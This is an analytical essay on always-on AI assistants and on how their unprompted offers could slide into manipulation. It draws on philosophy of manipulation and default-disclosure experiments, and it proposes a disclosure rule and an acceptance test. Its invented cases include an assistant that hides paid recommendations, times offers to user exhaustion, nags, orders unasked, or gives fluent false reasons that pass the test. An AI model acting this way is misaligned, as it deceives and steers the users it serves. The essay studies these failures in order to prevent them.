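# Where helpful anticipation ends and manipulation begins for always-on AI assistants

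## How always-on assistants anticipate what people want

An always-on AI assistant, or ambient assistant, runs continuously, observes its user's activity, and can speak or act without a request, whereas an ordinary chatbot waits for a question. Anticipation means offering or doing something before the user asks, based on an inference about what she will want. For example, the assistant might remind her of an invoice she forgot to send, or propose a menu for a party she mentioned last week.

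Good anticipation saves people time and trouble. But a running record of someone's habits and the freedom to choose the timing and wording of an offer would also help anyone who wanted to steer that person. Manipulation usually means influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion and that people normally think is wrong. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes it, and consumer law has its own standards. Anyone writing rules for an always-on assistant has to turn these ideas into something a model can follow and a tester can check. It helps to start by identifying where in the system influence enters.

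Researchers mostly call these assistants proactive, but they use the word loosely. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain that it covers simple reminders as well as systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them. They cite a stricter definition from organisational psychology, in which proactive behaviour starts from the actor's own initiative and aims to change what happens next. By that definition, an ambient assistant that works well changes what its user does. Since it will certainly influence the user, the question for rule-writers is how it may do so.

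### What the products do

By December 2026 Meta, Google and OpenAI all offer an assistant of this kind to the public.

Meta launched Muse in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own walled-off computer in the cloud, connects to the apps its user chooses, and keeps working after she closes the app. It remembers details she mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. For instance, it can turn a recipe video she saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or recall her friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations. Muse checks with her before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it shows her a log of everything it has done and plans to do. Meta also says it keeps her conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports Meta's statement that the product carries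 no advertising.

Google announced two features that anticipate what users want in May, in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Once a user opts in, Daily Brief works in the background, gathering urgent Gmail messages and upcoming calendar events from her connected apps, ranking them by her goals and suggesting next steps. She can adjust it by giving a thumbs up or thumbs down. Gemini Spark takes on longer jobs, some of which run on a trigger she sets once, such as checking each month's card statement for new or hidden subscription fees. It is designed to ask before spending money or sending email. Google first offered Spark on its most expensive subscription. By July, it had also opened Spark to the cheaper Pro plan in Malaysia, according to *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), Google's page for users there. In October, Li (2026) reported in *Gemini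 ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that Google was integrating Spark into the main Gemini chat.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, from September 2026, presents the company's assistants, called dots, as "always-on agents". On December 2 the company extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one of the household examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, a post on a software vendor's blog, quotes OpenAI's account of "proactive research", in which a dot uses read-only tools to read its user's connected apps when she isn't working with it. The Japanese version of the launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that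 a dot learns its user's preferences and ways of thinking as they work together. Dots can also help with purchases. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Plus users in the United States now get Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

These companies are describing how they intend their products to behave, which is weaker evidence than measurements of what the products do. Still, they all describe an assistant that reads widely without being prompted and asks for permission before it spends money.

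The assistant mostly reads mail, calendars and documents, though that may change. Meta plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses. Osmonbekov (2026), reporting for Fortune on an essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describes the company's vision as an assistant that is present while its user sleeps, lifts weights and bakes with her daughter. Such an assistant may detect that she slept badly, in addition to what her calendar can show, such as that she worked late.

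In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger who has tested Muse and dots, gives a user's view. He says these services monitor his inbox, calendar and to-do list and work out what to nudge him about. He is delighted with them. He thinks unprompted contact is what keeps people using such a service after they have tried their first idea, but that too much of it, or suggestions that feel "creepy", will make them switch it off. Both observations seem right, and together they describe a commercial incentive. The company gains from increasing unprompted contact until the user objects, which may not be the point where more contact stops being good for her.

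### From observation to offer

*From Sight to Insight* (Dong, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Meta's Reality Labs who was speaking for herself, summarizes the ideal assistant in three verbs: observe, understand, provide. This is fair, but "provide" obscures most of the choices that matter here, so the process is worth examining in more detail.

Anticipation starts with observing the user. Dong divides the traces people leave into active ones, such as emails, posts and questions, and passive ones, such as the websites they visit and the music they play. A user knows that she wrote an email, but she may not realize that her passive traces, taken together, reveal anything about her.

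The assistant infers from these traces that she tends to order food on days when she works past eight. She never stated this and may not have noticed it. It is an estimate and may not hold tonight.

Next the assistant decides whether to intervene. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant's day as a series of opportunities, each with two linked decisions. The assistant either starts an interaction or stays silent, and if it starts one, it also decides what to say, in what tone and detail, and how much initiative to take. Staying silent is presumably the right choice most of the time.

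If the assistant does intervene, it selects personal context and builds an offer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, give a compact formal model of this part. Write G for the task the user has handed over and Z for everything private the assistant may look at, including her preferences and past experience. The assistant first retrieves the part of Z that bears on the task:

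Z′ = Retrieve(G, Z)

It then combines Z′ with the public facts X about the available options and produces three things:

(G, X, Z′) → (c, r, s)

Here c is the option the assistant puts forward, which may be nothing; r is the rationale that connects the option to this particular user; and s is any further help the assistant offers, such as preparing the next step. Together, these make up the proposal the user sees, and in this model she makes the final decision.

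Wang and colleagues built their model for recommendations within a task the user has delegated. An ambient assistant also chooses when to act, so describing it requires a fourth element, the time t. It may then carry out the recommended action c instead of proposing it.

The assistant then uses her response to decide how to help next time. Xuan and colleagues sort what it can learn into five kinds of preference: when interventions are welcome, which areas of life matter most to her, how much control she keeps, how she likes things phrased, and how all this varies with place and activity. They trained an assistant on interactions with 1,000 simulated people and let it adapt to individuals through simple feedback. The 34 human participants in their study reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. This is good evidence that adaptation makes an assistant more pleasant to live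 with, but not that the assistant influences people fairly, because people who are skilfully steered might give the same ratings. Zargham and colleagues identify a similar gap in the standard questionnaires for judging software, which researchers validated on systems that wait for commands. Evaluations often overlook whether people feel they consented to actions they didn't request.

### When to interrupt

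Researchers have worked out the decision to intervene more carefully than any of the other steps. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, by An, surveys this work using a single rule: intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected burden of interrupting. An argues that interruptibility researchers formalised this burden rigorously between 1999 and 2017, but had no assistant that could do much once it had the user's attention. Developers of proactive agents since 2024 have capable assistants, but they have rediscovered the burden only in part. One system accounts for false alarms, for example, and another for mental load.

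A small calculation shows how the rule works. Let p be the probability that the user wants the offer, B the benefit to her if she does, and K the cost to her if she does not. Compared with staying silent, speaking is worth

pB − (1 − p)K

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that she wants the offer at 0.7, the benefit at 4 and the cost of an unwanted offer at 3, in whatever units it uses for both. Then 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.8 − 0.9 = 1.9. The result is positive, so the assistant speaks. With these stakes the break-even probability is K/(B + K), or 3/7, and an assistant less than about 43 per cent sure should keep quiet. (The sum treats B as net of the moment's attention that even a welcome offer takes.)

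This rule is sensible for the problem it addresses. Xuan and colleagues note that badly timed help erodes trust until people ignore or disable the assistant, and an assistant that weighed interruptions properly would give less of it. But the formula only covers whether an offer is worth the disturbance. It doesn't account for how the assistant persuades people to accept, whether with a true reason, a misleading one or none.

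It is also hard to estimate p. An points out that designers of mobile health apps can learn good timing by randomising when the app speaks and checking the results against a validated short-term outcome. Nobody has such an outcome for assistance with life in general. The obvious substitute is whether the user accepts the offer. Xuan and colleagues describe an earlier project, Proactive Agent, whose developers trained on people's judgements to accept or reject offers of help. Acceptance is easy to record and often tracks what people want, but an assistant can also raise it without making a better offer.

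### The evening-meal case

In this invented example, a woman often orders takeaway after working late, and her always-on assistant has inferred the habit. One evening when she has worked late, the assistant does one of five things.

- **Version A:** it suggests her usual restaurant and says why, namely that she has worked late and often orders from there when she does.
- **Version B:** it makes the same suggestion without saying why.
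- **Version C:** it suggests a restaurant that pays the assistant's provider, the company that runs it, and does not disclose the payment.
- **Version D:** it does as in C, but waits for signs of exhaustion, because she then accepts more often.
- **Version E:** it orders her usual meal unasked and gives her five minutes to cancel.

In all five versions, the assistant starts with the same knowledge of her habit, so an objection to the watching itself would apply equally to each. The differences come later. A and B differ only in whether she receives the rationale r. In C, the payment affects the option c. In D, the assistant keeps the option from C but uses a further observation about her condition to change the time t. In E, the assistant acts at the point where it makes a proposal in A.

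None of the companies above describes its product as doing what happens in C, D or E. All three require the user's approval before a purchase, and Meta says Muse has no advertising. But E is close to things people already choose. Siegler reports that many early adopters have their agents do some tasks automatically in the background. One sample preference in Xuan and colleagues' scheme is for the agent to ask before any purchase over $50, which would usually let it order a takeaway for one without asking.

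The intervention rule captures only some of the differences among the five versions. It gives A and B the same value, 1.9, if she is as likely to want the meal with the explanation as without it. It handles E somewhat better, because it can count an unwanted dinner at the door as worse than an unwanted message. If that harm is set at 10 instead of 3, the value of ordering becomes 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, so the assistant should not order. If she reliably sees the notice on her phone and cancels within the five minutes, the harm falls back towards 3 and the rule favours ordering.

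The rule goes badly wrong in D, at least if the assistant treats accepting a suggestion as wanting it. Suppose she accepts the paid restaurant seven times in ten on an ordinary evening and nine times in ten when she is exhausted. The sum for the exhausted evening is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.3, against 1.9 for the ordinary one, so an assistant following the rule would wait until she is worn out. This misuses the rule, since p should stand for what she really wants, and tiredness may not have changed that. But to use it correctly, the assistant must be able to tell whether she accepted because she wanted the restaurant or because she was tired, and the rule offers no way to do that.

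### Kinds of influence

Ordinary language already has names for some kinds of influence. To persuade someone honestly is to offer reasons and let the person weigh them. To coerce someone is to use force, or a threat that makes the consequences of refusing too severe. A nudge, as Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the word, is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately builds into a decision to get people to choose better. The usual example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level.

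Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with a list of tactics commonly called manipulation, including nagging, guilt trips, playing up a fear, and making someone doubt her own judgement. These tactics have little in common except that they are neither coercion nor rational persuasion. That can't serve as a definition without further argument, because many harmless influences, such as charm, may fit the description too.

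Version A looks like mild persuasion. None of the five is coercion, but the other four are harder to classify. A defender of B might call it a nudge towards a meal she likes, and E resembles a nudge that sets a default, except that this default costs money.

Defenders of nudges often argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon has to state the odds as either a 90 per cent chance of survival or a 10 per cent chance of death. Likewise, an assistant that makes an offer has to choose when to make it and how to word it. The encyclopedia entry responds with the example of a packed subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing door. Similarly, the assistant in version D has to suggest dinner at some time, but that does not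 justify choosing the time when she is least able to refuse. The unavoidability argument is also weaker for ambient assistants because, unlike a cafeteria that has to display its food somehow, they can simply say nothing.

The encyclopedia separates two questions that people tend to conflate when arguing about manipulation: which influences are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). An answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. For example, if manipulation covers every influence except coercion and rational persuasion, and is always wrong, then nobody may ever influence anyone except by argument or justified coercion, which almost no one believes. A rule can prohibit manipulation outright if it defines the term narrowly. With a broad definition, it needs a list of permitted cases, and drafters will make most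 of the real decisions when they write that list.

Answering the evaluation question also requires distinguishing process harm, the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage that follows. Either can occur alone. In version C, the paid restaurant might be cheaper than her usual one and just as good, so she loses nothing by eating there. If the hidden payment still wrongs her, the harm is only in the process. In version A, the assistant might be entirely open with her, but after forty such evenings she might have less money and worse digestion than if it had kept quiet, which would be outcome harm without process harm.

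The intervention rule above counts only outcomes, such as a meal she wanted or an interruption she didn't want. An engineer could add process harm to K, so that a suggestion with a hidden payment behind it carries a larger penalty than an open one. The arithmetic would be easy, but to know when to apply the penalty, the assistant would need a way to recognise the wrong kind of influence, which is the identification question again.

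## Checking whether the influence is hidden

One popular answer to the identification question is that manipulation is hidden from the person being manipulated. Rule-writers have reason to hope this is right, because an assistant that hides something can usually stop hiding it, and a tester can check whether it has.

### The case for hiddenness

The political theorist Alan Ware offered an early version of this test in *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981), which asks what manipulation does to democracy. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) sets out his four conditions. First, the manipulator changes what the target values or chooses, or her reasons for choosing it. Second, he does this by limiting her alternatives or "structuring" them, for instance by withholding information, so that she becomes more likely to choose as he wishes. Third, she doesn't know or understand how he is affecting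 her choice. Fourth, he is the kind of agent people would normally hold responsible for the results. For Ware, the target's ignorance distinguishes manipulation from other uses of power.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave the idea its most influential form in 2019. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their formula, "manipulation is hidden influence". They define an influence as hidden if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The second condition matters for assistants because people don't notice everything that affects them. An influence that a user could discover with a glance or a simple question isn't hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) applies the idea to information technology and adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people decide.

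*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) criticizes this account but also gives one of the best arguments for it. When an influence is completely open, it is hard to say what is wrong with it if the target goes along willingly, and it looks like coercion if she goes along unwillingly. That seems to leave no room for manipulation. Hiddenness distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion, since persuaders and coercers need their targets to see what is being offered or threatened, while a manipulator needs his target not to see what he is doing. The account also explains what the target loses. If governing her own life requires her to reflect on her motives, an influence she doesn't notice takes away some of that control, because she can't reflect on it.

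Influence is easier to hide in technology that people have stopped noticing. *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's observation that someone hammering attends to the nail and notices the hammer only when it fails. Practised users stop noticing their phones in the same way. Meanwhile, software can arrange the options differently for each of them. Susser's example is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When it detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed her a graph of the decline beside "10 Healthy Work Habits". One of the habits was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme, but she could not see that it was advertising.

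An ambient assistant is a slightly odd case for this theory because it draws attention to itself whenever it speaks. But the user sees none of the reading, inferring and choosing it does before it makes an offer.

### Hidden intentions

In the Garmin example, the user sees the influence but misses its purpose. Two philosophical accounts treat a hidden purpose as the essential feature of manipulation. Radim Bělohrad argues that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. Gregory Whitfield defines manipulation as trying to move someone away from what she wants by methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and let him deny them. Both accounts fit version C of the evening-meal case, where the woman knows that the assistant is suggesting a restaurant but not that the restaurant is paying for the suggestion.

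Testing a machine for hidden intentions is awkward, though. According to *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022), philosophers almost always assume that manipulation must be intentional, although a few, such as Kate Manne, allow that people can manipulate unwittingly. An assistant trained to get its offers accepted might learn to wait until the user is exhausted, as in version D, even if nobody at the company intended it. A tester can avoid this dispute by asking what determined the offer. If the payment changed which restaurant the assistant named, the payment belongs in the explanation, whatever anyone intended.

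### Manipulation in plain sight

Both accounts have trouble with open manipulation. When a teenager nags for a new phone, or a group of adolescents presses a friend to smoke, the target can see the tactic and the aim. In another case, which Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her again and again that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels. In a case from Moti Gorin, an office worker openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that the colleague will lose a promotion they both want. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is approaching thirty and sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is getting them, but still begins to wonder whether she should have children.

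An assistant could easily do something similar. Suppose it suggests the user's usual restaurant at eight, at half past eight and again at nine, each time explaining that it did so because she worked late. It hides nothing, but by the third message she may order just to stop the messages.

Defenders of hiddenness can try to reclassify these cases. They can say that Janice's father coerced her if she could not resist, and that otherwise she acted on a bad reason, as people often do. Jongepier and Klenk think the appeal to coercion is attractive for anyone who holds that coercion and manipulation differ only in degree. But few people would say that Janice's father coerced her, and describing what he gave her as a bad reason leaves out the repetition, which mostly explains why she gave in. Defenders can also distinguish kinds of awareness, since Zaire may know in the abstract that the advertisements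 are working on her without grasping it as it happens. This may well be true, but it makes hiddenness nearly impossible to test, because no notice can guarantee the right kind of awareness. Whitfield sometimes retreats to the claim that the manipulator needs only "plausible deniability". Noggle asks to whom the denial has to be plausible, and how plausible.

Klenk also has an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator the moment she sees through him, even though he has done nothing differently. Whether he manipulated her would depend on how alert or lucky she was. It would also start to seem that she had a duty to catch him, and that governments should teach the public to spot such tricks instead of restraining the people who use them.

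A defender could avoid this by defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. Klenk replies that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum explicitly reject that definition. It still seems the better one for a rule-writer, because it judges an assistant by its conduct, which a tester can examine without knowing what each user noticed.

Hidden influence is not always manipulative either. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation without the patient noticing. The nurse isn't hiding anything or manipulating anyone. Likewise, an assistant that silently skips restaurants already closed for the night is just being useful.

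So hiddenness is only a warning sign of manipulation, though a good one. Noggle thinks covert manipulation is probably worse than open manipulation, other things being equal, partly because people find it harder to resist. An assistant also has less excuse than most persuaders for hiding its reasons, since it can usually write them down with almost no effort.

### What an assistant can hide

An assistant can keep at least five things from its user, and a short notice reveals some of them much better than others.

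| What the assistant can hide | In the evening-meal case | What a short notice can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| That it inferred something | She tends to order after working late | All of it, in a few words |
| Which data it used | Her calendar, past orders, perhaps card payments | The kinds of data, but not how the model weighed them |
| Why it spoke now | She has just stopped work, or she is exhausted | The trigger, if anyone knows what it was |
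| Who paid | The restaurant pays the provider | That there was a payment, but less easily how far it changed the choice |
| Which options it left out | Cheaper restaurants, or the leftovers in the fridge | Little beyond how many it considered and how it narrowed them down |

Payment is the easiest of these to disclose and probably the one a provider has most reason to hide. Timing can be harder to disclose. The assistant can quote a trigger that a developer wrote by hand, but if a trained model picked the moment by combining hundreds of signals, there may be no short, accurate explanation. Omitted options are harder still, because any list of them would be far longer than the offer. The rationale in Wang and colleagues' model connects the chosen option to the user, but it doesn't cover the timing or the options that weren't chosen.

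Susser asks for much more than a notice. He wants companies to be entirely forthcoming about what these systems are for and how they work. He also wants designers to make the system's workings visible now and then, even if this makes the product less smooth to use. A full explanation would presumably help regulators and researchers more than a user deciding what to have for dinner. The user needs a sentence or two, which raises the question of how much difference such a short explanation makes.

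### Telling people about the nudge

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that default options "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, telling people about a default should weaken its effect. Several experiments have tested this.

In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments a person wants if she becomes too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, averaging about 50 years old. (The article gives their number as both 758 and 1,027.) Some received a form with the boxes already ticked for prolonging life, and others a form ticked for comfort. The researchers told half of them about the defaults before they filled it in and the other half only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

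The defaults did not affect people's overall goal, which was comfort in more than three-quarters of the answers, but they did affect choices about five specific treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Among people who received no warning, 46.9 per cent of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default, against 30.2 per cent when prolonging life was, a gap of about 17 percentage points. With a warning, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 per cent, a gap of about 10 points, so the warning may have weakened the defaults' effect but did not remove it. Among those who learned about the default afterwards and then chose again on the blank form, an 11-point gap remained.

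Participants learned from the notice that other people had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat the ticked boxes as a recommendation. In that respect the test was demanding, but the choices were hypothetical and the participants were unusually well educated. With the warning, the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of all five treatments.

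Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), went further and told people how the default was meant to influence them. In one experiment, 363 students imagined joining a social network and made 20 choices about sharing their information. They shared an average of 6.41 items when sharing was the default and 4.81 when it was not, and disclosure made no detectable difference to this gap. In another, 429 online workers could complete up to ten optional surveys for two cents each. They completed more when the surveys were already ticked, whether or not they had read the disclosure.

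The researchers also offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at a university. Without disclosure, everyone took whipped cream when it came by default, and 6 per cent took it when they had to ask. With a sign explaining the default and its purpose, the figures were 90 and 2 per cent. The gap fell from 94 percentage points to 88, a change the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

Steffel and colleagues explain this by the order in which people think. Someone given a default first looks for reasons to keep it, and those early reasons count for more than later ones. Knowing about this doesn't tell her how to correct for it. Asking people to say why they preferred one option or the other did reduce the effect, because it made them consider both together. An assistant could do this fairly easily by asking, "Your usual tonight, or something else?"

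The two groups of researchers draw different lessons from similar results. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that if a default still works after people know about it, it doesn't depend on deceit, and policymakers can use it openly. Steffel and colleagues conclude that disclosure doesn't protect consumers. Both can be right, because disclosure means the influence is no longer hidden, but something may still be wrong with an influence that people can't counter even when they know about it. On the hidden-influence account, the disclosed default is no longer manipulative. Anyone who thinks Janice's father manipulated her has reason to doubt this, and so does Klenk, who judges manipulation by whether the influencer cared about showing people reasons.

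All these experiments used defaults on forms and signs, so they apply most directly to version E, where the assistant orders dinner and gives the woman five minutes to cancel. They suggest that explaining the order to her would not make her much more likely to cancel it. They are weaker evidence about a spoken suggestion that she has to accept before anything happens, and no evidence about an assistant that adapts to one person over months.

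### A rule and a test

The hidden-influence account yields a fairly simple rule:

> The assistant may make an offer nobody asked for only if it can give the true reason for the offer and its timing.

A true reason has to name what made a difference to the suggestion. If the assistant says it suggested the restaurant because the woman worked late, then deleting the late evening from its records should make the suggestion disappear. If deleting the payment would change which restaurant it suggests, the reason has to mention the payment. The assistant can leave out ordinary facts that also make a difference, such as the restaurant being open, because they don't affect whether she should trust the suggestion. If a trained model set the timing in a way nobody can explain, the assistant fails the rule. Its developer would have to use a simpler trigger, which seems a reasonable sacrifice.

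The test is to make the same offer to randomly chosen groups of users, with and without the true reason, and compare how often they accept. Let a₀ be the share who accept without seeing the reason and a₁ the share who accept after seeing it. The quantity of interest is the drop:

d = a₀ − a₁

The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it. A positive d is evidence that the offer worked this way on some people. Suppose 70 per cent of users accept the paid restaurant when they don't know about the payment, and 45 per cent when they do. Then d is 25 points, and at least a quarter of users would have decided differently if they had known.

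With one offer per user, a tester needs about 60 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop that large at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect a drop from 70 to 65 per cent, she needs nearly 1,400 in each group. If a small pilot finds no drop, that is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

A drop can also have an innocent cause. The longer message may annoy people, or they may dislike being reminded how closely the assistant watches them. Giving a third group a notice of the same length, but with a true and unimportant fact in place of the reason, would help separate the effect of the length from the effect of the reason.

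Version A passes the rule as long as the reason it gives is the real one. Version B makes the same offer without the reason, so the test is to compare how often people accept each. If they accept both equally often, the provider gained nothing by withholding the reason, and B is acceptable by this standard as long as the assistant answers honestly when the woman asks why it spoke. If they accept B more often, the provider has learned that its users would want to know the reason and should start showing it.

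Version C fails, but a careless tester could miss this. The assistant could give the same explanation as in version A, that she has worked late and often orders in when she does. This would be true and would explain why the assistant brought up dinner, but not why it named this restaurant. The rule therefore has to require an explanation of why the assistant suggested this option as well as why it spoke up. If the assistant mentions the payment, as consumer law may require anyway, version C becomes an open advertisement and satisfies the disclosure rule, though she might still object to getting advertisements from her assistant.

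### How disclosure goes wrong

People may not read the notice. Susser's point about hammers applies to notices too, because users soon stop noticing a label that appears on every offer. If nobody reads the reason, d will be close to zero and the assistant will pass, however much the reason would have mattered. Steffel and colleagues worried about this in their own results, and ran further experiments in which disclosure changed how fair participants thought the default was, so those participants had evidently taken it in. A tester can ask a sample of users afterwards what the notice said, but should still calculate d for everyone who received it, because people who read notices probably differ from those who don't.

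False explanations are more dangerous, because a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any offer after the fact, and a pleasant false reason may well raise acceptance. The assistant would then score better in the comparison by lying. So the tester has to establish that the reason is true before she measures its effect on acceptance, and she can't simply take the provider's word for it. Susser argues that designers will have strong incentives to work against users' interests in ways that are very hard to detect, and that transparency therefore needs to come with strict accountability.

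An assistant can also give too many notices. One that makes twelve offers a day and discloses all five items in the table each time would give its user sixty facts to read. Noggle describes a political version, which the theorist Andrew Sabl calls "heresthetic overload". Politicians release huge amounts of information and then supply a slanted way of making sense of it, so they don't need to hide what they are doing. A provider could similarly bury the disclosure of a payment in the ninth line of a scrolling explanation.

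The assistant therefore has to choose what to disclose unprompted, and a sensible rule is to disclose what the user would otherwise get wrong. Someone who has let an assistant order her dinners for months will assume that it knows what she orders. She will probably also assume that restaurants aren't paying it to recommend them. If they are, the assistant should say so clearly in the offer itself, while the list of data sources can wait until she asks. Providers can test these assumptions before launch by showing people the offer and asking why they think the assistant made it.

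## Checking whether it works through the person's reasons

Disclosure doesn't prevent all manipulation. Janice's father hid nothing, and people mostly kept the experimenters' defaults even after reading about them. Other accounts therefore examine how an influence affects someone's reasoning, whether or not she knows about it. They start from the claim that manipulation bypasses reason, meaning that it changes what someone does without engaging her ability to weigh reasons.

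### Two readings of "bypassing"

On a strict reading, an influence bypasses reason only if the target's reasoning plays no part in the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a Coke. Real subliminal messages almost certainly do much less. Hardly any other influence bypasses reason in this sense. Guilt trips and peer pressure give the target something to think about, so a rule against bypassing reason would permit them. It would also permit all five versions of the evening-meal case, because in each the woman has a chance to think before dinner arrives.

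The loose reading covers any influence that works by something other than reasons. That includes the guilt trip, but also showing a gruesome picture of what smoking does to someone who already knows the risks, or appealing to the Golden Rule by asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds the example of smiling at a clerk in the hope of better service. On this reading, an assistant would break the rule if it reminded its user of her father's birthday by showing her a photograph of the two of them.

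One solution is to count fitting emotions as part of reason. This seems right, because people often notice what matters by feeling something about it. But the rule-writer then has to say which emotions fit the situation, and the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to settle that.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, raises the further difficulty that people accept much of what they hear on trust and often choose the option they recognise, in both cases without conscious deliberation. These shortcuts can be sensible. If the assistant says that the restaurant closes at ten and its user believes it without thinking it over, nobody has manipulated her.

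### Manipulating people with good reasons

A more surprising problem for the bypassing view is that some manipulators depend on their targets reasoning well. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) builds to this point through a series of cases. In the first, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. He needs them to reason that a man who shares their faith deserves their vote, so he can't be bypassing their reasoning.

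The natural reply is that he subverts the voters' reasoning instead, because it rests on a false belief about him. So Gorin looks for cases without that flaw. In one, a man plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months. To gain her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true information. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he told her was true, and she had good reason to trust him. Yet if she later read about the plan in his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.

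An assistant earns trust through hundreds of small services, so someone judging it has to ask what that trust is for. If the task is only to judge a single piece of advice, it is plausible to say that the advice was fine and only the plan was bad.

Gorin explains these cases by building on the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators judge reasons by whether they work, not by whether they are good. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones, but Gorin points out that a manipulator will use a good reason when it works best. Software trained to get its offers accepted could easily fit this description. It might give excellent reasons for months only because its users respond to them.

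### Repairing the account

If manipulation doesn't bypass reason, perhaps it makes reasoning go wrong. In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A false belief falls short, and so does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also go wrong, when the person dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Anne Barnhill's version adds that the result is typically not in the target's interest.

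Philosophers call this the trickery account, and it is fairly easy to use. Suppose the assistant says "Only two couriers left near you" on a quiet evening. A tester reading the transcript can see that the statement is false and the urgency unwarranted. She could also see when a true statement gives a trivial discount more prominence than the price.

It is less clear whose ideals should count. Noggle used the influencer's own, so on his account a company that sincerely believed everyone should crave takeaway food wouldn't be manipulating people by cultivating that craving. Werner (2024) objects that an account centred on the influencer can't ignore whether the influencer's ideals are valid. Jason Hanna uses objective standards instead, but that requires the assistant's developer to know what people ought to want.

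The trickery account also struggles with pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Carola's belief may be true and her alarm fitting, so Mark may not have tricked her. In a 2025 book, Noggle deals with such cases by widening trickery to cover mistakes in general. On his mistake account, pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement (akrasia, or weakness of will), which also counts as a mistake.

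That fits some nagging. When the assistant keeps suggesting a takeaway for dinner, its user may give in while still thinking she ought to cook. But she may also sensibly decide that ordering one is worth it for a quiet evening. In that case she has made no mistake, yet the repetition looks just as manipulative. Philosophers haven't settled this dispute. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an issue for September 2026 in which Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each respond to the other's theory, with comments from four more philosophers to follow in March 2027.

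A third repair concerns how people respond to reasons. Hanna thinks at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Gorin suggested in 2018 that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo, whose version the encyclopedia describes as especially sophisticated, thinks the manipulator exploits someone's ability to act on reasons so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason.

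One problem with these accounts, according to the encyclopedia, is that there are many kinds of reasons. The woman in the evening-meal case may have a medical reason to eat less salt, a financial one to cook, and a strong preference for noodles. An assistant that tracked her medical reasons above all would be very irritating, but one that tracked only her current preferences could take advantage of her mistaken belief that the noodles are low in salt. Still, the word "track" helpfully suggests an experiment, since an influence that tracks reasons should change when the reasons do.

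Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. As the encyclopedia describes his view, manipulation has no sharp boundary, and influences resemble the clear cases to varying degrees. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites them. The features that make the metaphor apt include getting into the target's head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects she doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in that situation, but no single one is required.

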